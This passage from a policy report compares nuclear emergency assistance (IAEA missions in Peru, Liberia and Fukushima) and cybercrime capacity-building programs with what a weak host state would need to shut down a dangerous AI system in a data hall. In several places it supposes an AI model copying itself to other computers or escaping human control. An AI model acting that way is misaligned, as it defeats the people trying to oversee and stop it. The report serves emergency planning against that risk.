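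Peru sent a second request on 1 February. France treated the man until May, and the United States paid. When his symptoms returned, Peru asked for help a third time, and Chile treated him in 2013.

The team arrived from another continent two days after the request, which is quick, but the source had been safe since the first night, so the team came to treat injuries rather than to stop a danger. A case in Liberia is closer to a shutdown. In May 2024, staff at the main hospital in Monrovia detected an unidentified radioactive source in a maintenance room. Liberia had not yet joined the convention, but its environmental agency asked the IAEA for help. The IAEA reports that two specialists arrived on 21 May, found caesium-137 in a storm drain and had it in secure storage by the next day. Liberia was still at an early stage of writing its nuclear rules. The data hall's host might be in a similar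 position, with a weak regulator and a hazard in a building that officials can enter.

| Step | Counted from | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Peru asks for help | The accident | 8 days |
| The team reaches Lima | Peru's first request | 2 days |
| Treatment in France ends | Peru's second request | 3 to 4 months |
| The team secures Liberia's source | Its arrival | 1 day |
| The same | Liberia's request, on an unstated date in May | 3 weeks at most |

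### Why Japan did not use the convention after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. It was the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl. IAEA (2011) notes that Japan supplied information under the notification treaty but did not invoke the Assistance Convention, which was created in response to Chernobyl and lets states request help. IAEA experts who visited that spring criticised the government for not invoking it.

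No official explanation from Japan has come to light, but RANET could offer little help with the reactors at the time. Its teams could measure radiation, find radioactive sources and treat patients. It did not yet cover advice on bringing a damaged plant under control, which Japan needed most urgently.

Japan could also get help directly from an ally. Two American specialists in Fukushima's type of reactor set off the day after the tsunami, and the United States soon sent many more people, ships and aircraft. Aoki (2026), in *U.S. Assistance to Japan*, calls it a massive effort. Going through the International Atomic Energy Agency would have meant signing a plan and dealing with another organisation when more than 160 countries and regions were already offering aid of all kinds. Japan's choice is therefore understandable, and it shows that a government may not ask for help through official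 channels even when it is badly overstretched.

The IAEA's members endorsed an action plan that September. In January 2012 a meeting of specialists recommended adding on-site advice for nuclear plants, and the 2013 edition of the manual included it. In June 2012 the IAEA set out for the first time how quickly it and its members should notify each other and exchange information. Fukushima Prefecture now has a RANET training center, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports. No accident on that scale has since tested the new arrangements.

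A network for AI emergencies could have the same weakness. If its register listed policy advisers and model testers but no one who could isolate a rack of servers, a host government would call Amazon or the US government instead, and a host without a powerful ally would have no one to call.

### Proposals for AI emergency plans

Since 2025, several writers have suggested building AI emergency plans from existing rules. One of the best-known proposals is *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, a TIME op-ed by Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore. Truby points to the World Health Organization's power to declare a global health emergency, the duty to report nuclear accidents, and the 24-hour police contact points under cybercrime treaties. He wants governments to agree on a definition of an AI emergency, a severity scale, triggers for raising the alarm,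 a global coordinator and a list of containment measures. They would also need ways to communicate if normal networks failed, such as authenticated radio. He would place all this within the United Nations without creating a new agency.

Truby's definition covers cases where officials only suspect AI involvement, which is sensible because a host government may have to act before anyone has examined the servers. But it also requires an event that "outstrips any single country's capacity to cope". On a strict reading, the data hall would not qualify, since the United States or France could probably deal with 300 chips. The IAEA's practice is better suited to weak states. Florian Baciu, one of its response coordinators, said after the Liberian mission that even a fairly minor event can become an emergency in a country without the resources or training to handle it.

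In a second TIME op-ed, Truby discusses a superintelligent system that has escaped human control. According to the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, he asks who could negotiate with such a system on humanity's behalf, and calls for agreed shutdown measures and a single authorised channel of communication. A plan for that much larger problem might not help a state that cannot shut down AI systems in a data hall on its territory.

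Other proposals differ on who should run the response. Chatham House, a British research institute, suggests that existing organisations prepare crisis protocols they could use without waiting for states to agree. The UN's digital technology office, for example, could write one for cross-border AI incidents. In an article carried by Singapore Law Watch, former UN advisers on AI prefer a new international agency that would support incident reporting and help governments strengthen their regulators. A new agency would probably take years to negotiate. Protocols could be ready sooner, but the UN office has no engineers to send.

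China is adapting its emergency system to cover AI. The system has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that developers' safety policies, which include tests for dangerous capabilities and safeguards planned in advance, could supply the first two. It also discusses the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which gives them two days to report some serious incidents, as long as the IAEA's team took to reach Lima, and five days to report some others.

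Most of these proposals are about warning and coordination. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), like Truby's first op-ed, cites the duty to notify other states of a nuclear accident. The host government would learn about the data hall from such a notification, but it would not receive people who could find the right racks. A country may also lack the domestic powers to carry out an agreed plan. TIME reported a London think tank's warning that even Britain could not compel AI companies to share information or restrict access to their models in an emergency.

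### Testing the comparison

The nuclear system can draw on people who already work for governments. The two French experts in Peru came from a public radiation institute and a military hospital, so France could send them. Many of the leading experts on advanced AI models work for a handful of companies. But the data hall mainly needs someone who can match network addresses to machines and isolate them safely. Cloud companies, universities and national supercomputing centers employ many people with that skill. An AI assistance system could copy RANET's rule on private resources directly, with each government certifying the companies whose engineers it would lend.

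The model's developer would still be useful, because its staff might know how the system behaves when disconnected or whether it tends to leave copies of itself elsewhere. The developer may not want to share that information with foreign officials, and especially not with a rival company's engineers. A confidentiality clause like Article 6 would help a little. In most cases, though, the team could disconnect the servers without learning the developer's secrets, and ask the developer to search separately for other copies.

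Radiation is easy to measure with the right instrument, so the team in Monrovia could identify caesium-137 and show that the rest of the building was safe. No handheld detector can tell a harmful AI model from a bank's fraud-detection software. Power readings and network traffic can show that machines are in heavy use, but working out what they are doing requires access to the servers or their logs. Even a good instrument helps only if people use it properly. The workers in Chilca had a radiation monitor on the floor all night, but they used it only to check that the source had left its container and did not check that it had returned.

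Nuclear specialists also share decades of standards on doses, safe distances and secure storage, so two teams from different countries that measure radiation at the same site should agree on whether it is dangerous. No comparable agreement exists on how to show that an AI system is off and will stay off. A few governments could write a basic checklist covering power, network connections, stored copies and other rented accounts, without settling the harder question of how dangerous a particular model is.

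Nuclear and AI emergencies differ more in speed. A two-day response would be much too slow for a model that the tenant can copy in minutes, whereas a caesium source stays where it is until someone moves it, and thieves cannot duplicate it. An AI assistance network would therefore have to give most of its help remotely. Governments could also sign the assistance plan in advance, leaving blank only the address, the tenant and the engineers' names.

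| Part of the nuclear system | What exists for AI | Could states copy it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact points open day and night | Cybercrime contact points and incident response teams | Yes, if someone tests them |
| Register of teams | No international register | Yes, including companies that governments certify |
| Request form and assistance plan | No common version | Yes, with most of the plan signed beforehand |
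| Exercises | Cybersecurity exercises | Yes, by adding a data-hall shutdown |
| Immunity and liability rules | Terms agreed case by case | Only by treaty, with the victims' governments bearing more of the cost |
| Agency with its own responders | Institutes that test and measure AI models | Not soon |
| Instrument that identifies the hazard | No counterpart | No |
| Hazard that cannot copy itself | No counterpart | No |

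The lack of an IAEA equivalent for AI may be the hardest gap to fill. The IAEA has existed since 1957, and its emergency center has 29 permanent experts and more than 200 other staff on standby, according to Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience*. The nearest equivalent for AI is an international network of government AI institutes that develops shared methods for testing models. Kenya was a founding member, but Malaysia, Indonesia and the UAE were not. The network could maintain a register and write the request form, but sending people into another country's data center would be very different from the work its members created it to do.

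A trusted agency can sometimes go where no government's team could. Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant on 4 March 2022, and IAEA inspectors reached it on 1 September with the agreement of both countries. Some stayed on, but they could only observe and report, because Russia kept control of the plant. The IAEA took almost six months to get in even though both countries had reason to fear a reactor accident. An armed group that earns rent from a data hall would have much less reason to let anyone in.

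## Building the capacity to act, and what the programs have achieved

A government that depends on foreign engineers has to call them again for every new data hall. The alternative is capacity building: training, legal drafting, equipment and advice that let a state shut systems down itself. This takes years, so it would come too late for the hospitals in the example, but it could help with later cases. Donors have long funded similar programs to fight cybercrime, and the results of those programs are the best available guide to what such help might achieve with AI systems.

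### From assessment to follow-up

A program usually begins by assessing what a country already has. Many assessments use a maturity model from the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) at the University of Oxford. The model, set out in *The CMM*, divides a country's cybersecurity into five areas: policy, culture, skills, law, and technical standards. Reviewers rate each factor within these areas at one of five stages, from "start-up" to "dynamic". To reach a stage, the country must show evidence for every indicator in it. Most indicators are yes-or-no questions.

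For an early review of Kosovo in February 2015, researchers spent three days interviewing officials, companies, academics and civil society groups (GCSCC's *Kosovo*). The final analysis and drafting of a review take another six weeks (GFCE's *Assess national cybersecurity capacity using a maturity model*). By June 2025, Oxford and its partners had carried out more than 140 reviews in over 96 countries (GCSCC's *CMM Reviews Around the World*). The list includes Indonesia, which had its only review nine years before the Surabaya attack, but not Malaysia, Kenya or the UAE.

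Law reform often follows the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened to countries worldwide in 2001. GLACY+, a joint project of the European Union and the Council of Europe, helped countries adopt matching laws and then trained their police, prosecutors and judges. It ran from March 2016 to February 2024 with a budget of €18.9 million and 17 priority countries (Cybil Portal's *GLACY+*). The number of priority countries later grew to 20 (Council of Europe's *Global Action on Cybercrime Extended (GLACY)+*).

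Its successor, GLACY-e, began in August 2023 as a 30-month project with €5.6 million (Council of Europe's *Project Summary* (2023)). It now has €13.3 million and runs until December 2028, according to the Council of Europe's *Project Summary* (2025). Eight hub countries, including Ghana, the Philippines and Chile, share what they have learned with their neighbours. The project also serves 26 other countries (EU Global Threats programme's *GLACY-e*).

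Article 19 of the Budapest Convention requires members to let their authorities search and seize computer systems, make the data on them inaccessible, and order anyone who knows how a system works to provide the information they need. Under a law that follows it, police investigating the break-ins could seize the servers in the data hall and make the server company identify the right racks. But Article 19 is meant for criminal investigations, so a judge might question an order whose main purpose was to stop the system.

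Cyber4Dev, another EU project, worked mainly on national strategies and incident response teams. It ran from December 2017 to January 2024 with a budget of about €11 million (Capacity4dev's *Cyber Resilience for Development (Cyber4Dev)* (2023)). Cybil Portal's *Cyber Resilience for Development (Cyber4Dev)* lists its work in the Dominican Republic, one of nine priority countries. After a first visit in November 2019, advisers helped draft a cybersecurity law, assessed the national response team and recommended improvements. In December 2020 the team joined FIRST, a worldwide association of such teams. In May 2021, senior officials practised making decisions in a simulated large attack, and Cyber4Dev then planned more training to fill the gaps the exercise exposed.

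| Step | Counted from | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Dominican response team joins FIRST | Cyber4Dev's first visit | 13 months |
| First Dominican crisis exercise | The same visit | 18 months |
| Tonga launches a response team | Start of the first GLACY project in 2013 | About 3 years |
| The Philippines joins the Budapest Convention | The same start | More than 4 years |

The last two dates come from Cybil Portal's *GLACY*. All four show how long it took to create something, not how quickly the new institution responds to a warning.

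### What the evaluations measured

A program's outputs are what it directly produces, such as laws, trained people and new teams. Its outcomes are what officials then do with those outputs, including the requests they answer, the cases they complete and the time they take. For the data hall, the outcome that matters is the number of hours between the foreign warning and the shutdown.

Cyber4Dev reports that it trained more than 7,500 people in over 235 activities. Its published description lists aims that countries "will have" achieved, such as better response teams. It gives no measurements of whether countries achieved them.

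Cyber4Dev assessed Costa Rica's national response team in January 2021, trained staff that year and reassessed the team in August. Advisers were reviewing a draft national strategy in April 2022, the month the Conti attack shut down the finance ministry's systems. The training may have helped, since most of it went to other institutions and the damage might otherwise have been worse. Nobody can tell whether it did without figures on how quickly the team detected and contained incidents before and after the training.

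The Council of Europe reports that the GLACY projects reached 129 countries between March 2016 and December 2024. In that time, 25 countries joined the Budapest Convention, and 29 of the countries that received help had most of the necessary legislation in place. These are considerable outputs, and the laws in particular could outlast the projects.

An independent evaluation, Council of Europe (2023), covered nine cybercrime projects, including GLACY+, that were active between 2018 and 2021 and had a combined budget of €50.6 million. The evaluators credited the projects with 30 changes in legislation, four in policy and one in practice, though a more detailed count lists three in practice. They called the work "highly successful", partly because they treated a new law as an outcome. Under the stricter definition used here, most of the results they found were outputs. Six of the nine projects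 were unfinished, so the evaluation probably missed some later results.

The same evaluators found that changes in practice were much more common in the Council of Europe's work on human trafficking. Ten trafficking projects with a combined budget of only €5.6 million supported 13 such changes, and experts who visited 38 countries to check compliance with the trafficking treaty contributed to another 76. The equivalent assessments for cybercrime were on hold because the responsible committee was drafting a new protocol. The comparison is rough, since the trafficking visits covered mostly European countries and the evaluators had to judge what counted as a change, but it suggests that repeated checks on what officials do may be more useful than additional training.

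Some of the evidence of wider influence is weak. The evaluators cited about 22.8 million Bing search results for "Cybercrime and Convention" to show that the cybercrime work had affected political dialogue.

There is some better evidence on American programs. GAO's *Global Cybercrime* (2023), an audit for the US Congress, found that the State Department had not comprehensively evaluated the government's help to other countries, so its overall effect was likely to remain unknown. In June 2025, the department finished an evaluation of projects active in fiscal years 2019 to 2023. It found significant progress on three of four goals, including legislation and treaty membership. The fourth goal was enforcement, where arrests, prosecutions and convictions had risen in a few priority countries, but the evaluators saw room for improvement. These are real outcomes, but cybercrime was growing everywhere,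 so arrests might have risen without American help.

British programs report mostly on what they delivered. The UK government's *CSSF Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (23/24)* records that a program in Africa achieved almost all its outputs and had just started independent monitoring. The UK government's *CSSF Annual Review (23/24)* uses 11 "change stories" to describe the results of a global program. Such stories can show how a change came about, but a program has less reason to write one about a country where nothing changed.

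The African program supports joint police operations, and one of them is the closest example of officials learning to shut down computers. Between June and August 2025, after workshops for investigators, Interpol coordinated an operation in 18 African countries and Britain. According to Interpol, police in Angola closed 25 illegal cryptocurrency mining centers and confiscated equipment worth more than $37 million. They had to find buildings full of machines, enter them and turn off the power, and shutting down the data hall would require much of the same work. But the raids came more than a year after Angola banned mining in April 2024, and mining machines do not copy themselves to other computers, as an AI system might.

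| Program | Budget and dates | Main outputs | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLACY+ | €18.9 million, 2016–2024 | New laws and treaty members; trained police, prosecutors and judges | No separate figures for response times or completed cases found |
| GLACY-e | €13.3 million, 2023–2028 | Continues the same work | Still running |
| Cyber4Dev | About €11 million, 2017–2024 | Over 7,500 people trained | Stated as aims |
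| Nine Council of Europe projects, including GLACY+ | €50.6 million, active 2018–2021 | 30 changes in law, 4 in policy | 1 to 3 changes in practice |
| US State Department cybercrime program | Projects active 2019–2023 | New laws and treaty members | More arrests and convictions in a few countries |

Sheriff (2025), in *A Tale of Two Conferences*, calls the evaluation of cyber capacity-building programs "nascent". GCSCC's *Cyber Capacity Building Impact Evaluation* (2024) attributes this partly to disagreement about what the programs should achieve and for whom. At a conference in Ghana in November 2023, governments and organisations in the field committed to measuring results better. The GCSCC paper then proposed shared categories, a database of measures and a map of the existing evidence.

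IGF's *Cyber Capacity Building Impact Evaluation* (2024) uses the founding of an incident response team as an example. The outputs, such as certificates awarded, are easy to count, and the proposed outcomes include better detection and repair. Under long-term impacts, the paper has a question mark in place of one indicator and another in place of its data source.

### Why reform can leave practice unchanged

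A ministry could found a national response team that has a logo, a website, a legal mandate and a seat at international meetings, but no one to answer the telephone at night. Donors can easily verify the formal features, but not whether the team will respond when called, which matters more.

Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, call this "isomorphic mimicry", in which an organisation copies the form of a successful one without learning to do its work. For example, a 1996 survey in rural India found that 48% of teachers were absent from government schools, so there was often no teaching even though the schools existed and salaries were paid.

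In their account, this can persist without anyone being dishonest. Donors need visible results within a few years, and a government can provide some by passing a model law. The ministry gets money and praise for the law, so it has little reason to do the slower, less visible work of changing what its staff do every day. The result is a "capability trap", in which reforms continue but performance barely improves.

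The second part of their argument is "premature load bearing", which means giving a new organisation work that is too difficult too early. A response team with six employees might have to protect every ministry, run public campaigns and advise banks. If it also has to shut down an AI system at night, it will probably fail, and it may lose the political support it needs to improve as a result.

Pritchett and colleagues estimate that Haiti or Liberia would take many decades to reach India's level of state capability, and millennia to reach Singapore's. These estimates assume that past trends continue, but Singapore's rise within a few decades shows that trends can change. They also cover the state as a whole, while a shutdown needs only a few competent people, and a weak state can have one good laboratory or police unit.

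The theory also allows some imitation. Pritchett and colleagues accept that some problems have a universal technical solution, such as a vaccine. Much of a shutdown seems to be like this, since engineers isolate a rack the same way in Nairobi and Amsterdam, and a government can copy another country's contact form. Officials' willingness to wake a minister, or to give an unwelcome order to a landlord with powerful friends, is harder to copy.

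**Staff losses** make lasting change harder. American agencies and international experts told GAO that keeping highly trained staff was one of six shared challenges. GLACY+ had roughly €1 million per priority country over eight years, or €120,000 to €140,000 a year, which may be less than a large cloud company pays one senior engineer. Training makes officials more attractive to such companies, so a successful course can leave a ministry with fewer skilled people. The country keeps some of the benefit if these officials move to a local bank or carrier, and less if they emigrate.

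The Council of Europe has had the same difficulty. Its evaluators reported that in two recent cases, project offices paid much less than other organisations nearby, which made it harder to keep employees and left those who stayed overworked.

**Duplication among donors** takes up the time of the staff who stay. Four of Cyber4Dev's nine priority countries (Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Mauritius and Sri Lanka) were also priorities for GLACY+. Two organisations carried out separate maturity reviews of Ecuador in 2020. Not all of this is waste, because GLACY+ mostly trained police and courts while Cyber4Dev worked with response teams, and the two projects made their first visit to Ecuador together. But a small team that hosts several donors, answers similar questions from each and attends all their workshops has less time for incidents.

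### Do readiness scores predict performance?

Countries with more mature cybersecurity institutions tend to have better results, even after researchers control for other differences between countries. This average pattern is of limited use for predicting how one team would respond to a particular incident. Public health provides a much larger test, because researchers scored nearly every country's readiness for an epidemic just before one began.

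In October 2019, Johns Hopkins University and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, published the Global Health Security Index, which they produced with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It rated 195 countries, and the United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100. By the end of 2021, more than 800,000 Americans had died of COVID-19, and the country's death rate was among the highest of any rich country.

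One bad prediction does not discredit an index, so researchers compared scores and results across many countries. A 2020 paper in *Epidemiology & Infection* found that countries with higher scores detected their first case little or no sooner. The risk of an infected traveller arriving from China explained nearly two-thirds of the variation in detection times, and the scores explained little more. Higher scores were also associated with slightly more reported deaths per person by July 2020.

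These early comparisons had serious flaws. Rich countries scored well, but they also tested more people and kept better records of deaths, so they seemed to have more COVID-19. They also had more international travel and older populations, who were more likely to die. A 2022 analysis of 177 countries in *The Lancet* adjusted for age and other factors and still found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Trust in government and in other people was more closely associated with low infection rates.

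A 2023 paper in *BMJ Global Health* reached a more favourable conclusion. It used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, to correct for poor reporting, and adjusted for age. On this measure, countries with higher scores had lower mortality, although the United States still did far worse than its score suggested. Several of the researchers had worked on the index, which calls for some caution but does not invalidate the method.

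The index therefore probably measures something useful, but it is a poor guide to how any single country will perform in a crisis. It recorded whether governments had laboratories and plans, not whether leaders would use them or the public would follow advice. Cybersecurity scores such as the ITU's have the same weakness, and there is no measure like excess deaths to check them against. A donor deciding where to fund preparations for an emergency at a data hall would learn more from sending a test warning outside working hours than from these scores.

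### Programs and funding in 2025 and 2026

Funding has become scarcer. The United States paused most foreign aid in January 2025, cancelled the large majority of its development agency's programs that spring and closed the agency in July. In January 2026 it announced that it would leave the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), which helps donors coordinate to avoid duplication. It is unclear how much of the State Department's cybercrime training has survived. EUISS's *The future of cyber capacity building* notes that other donors also face budget pressures.

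The Council of Europe's work is less exposed, because the EU is its main donor. In 2024 its cybercrime office in Bucharest had seven projects worth more than €34 million and carried out 310 activities, according to the Council of Europe. Several countries, including the United States, made voluntary contributions to one project.

CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* reports that by the end of 2025 nearly all UN members had reformed their cybercrime laws or were doing so. A lack of legislation is therefore no longer the main gap. Many more governments should now have some power to seize a server, but probably far fewer have practised using it.

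The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, could help states build this capacity. More than 60 states signed it there, and it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Like the Budapest Convention, it provides for powers to seize computer systems and for 24-hour contact points. It also encourages states to train and equip one another. Human rights groups fear that governments will use its broad powers against critics. A donor that teaches officials to shut down servers quickly would need to take the same risk seriously.

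The UN has separate AI efforts, mainly meant to give poorer countries more computing power, data and skills. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The secretary-general has proposed a voluntary fund, initially of $1 billion to $3 billion. If these efforts succeed, more governments will become host states, and some of the people trained might later be able to help with a shutdown.

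National AI institutes have run joint tests of models, including agents. Staff learn from these tests how to recognise dangerous behaviour, but not how to locate servers in a building someone else owns. GLACY-e is slightly more relevant, since it aims to help prosecutors and judges with problems that AI raises in criminal cases.

No program described here appears to train officials to stop a hosted AI system. Cybercrime courses cover parts of the work, such as preserving evidence and contacting foreign police. They would also need to cover the data center, the carriers, the power supply and working to a deadline of hours.

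### The least the host state would need

The government hosting the data hall can be far less capable than Singapore's, as long as it has a few people who can do one job and a law that lets them do it. The times below are estimates for a country with working ministries and control of its territory.

| Need | Minimum | Time to build |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Three officials who share a duty phone, with an address that foreign teams have tested | 1–2 months |
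| Locations | A list of data centers, their carriers and a night contact for each | 3–6 months |
| Skills | Two engineers on call, from a university, carrier or cloud company if necessary, and a police officer who knows them | 3–6 months |
| Legal power | An official who may order a temporary disconnection at once, with a judge's review within days | 6–24 months |
| Practice | A timed drill at a real data center, twice a year | First drill after about 6 months |

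An on-call rota keeps the team small. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40 of them. If three officials share the on-call phone, the rota can also continue if one of them leaves for a job at a bank.

The law takes the longest. Malaysia's Cyber Security Act took effect almost five months after parliament passed it, not counting the time officials spent drafting it. Until a new law is ready, the government could rely on existing seizure powers and ask landlords to put an emergency disconnection clause in their leases. With those, it could probably carry out a basic shutdown after about six months, if the landlord cooperated. Building the capacity for a dependable shutdown would take 18 months to two years, roughly as long as the Dominican Republic took to go from the first visit to a national exercise.

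Each drill should start with an email from a foreign response team and end when an engineer confirms that the test servers are off and no copy is still running. Officials would time every step, fix the slowest one and repeat the drill. Donors could pay for the next stage of training only once the government had shared those times, which would give it a reason to improve the response itself and not just the paperwork. A government that has lost control of the road to the data hall could still practise the telephone calls and the network disconnection, but training would not get its engineers through the checkpoint.
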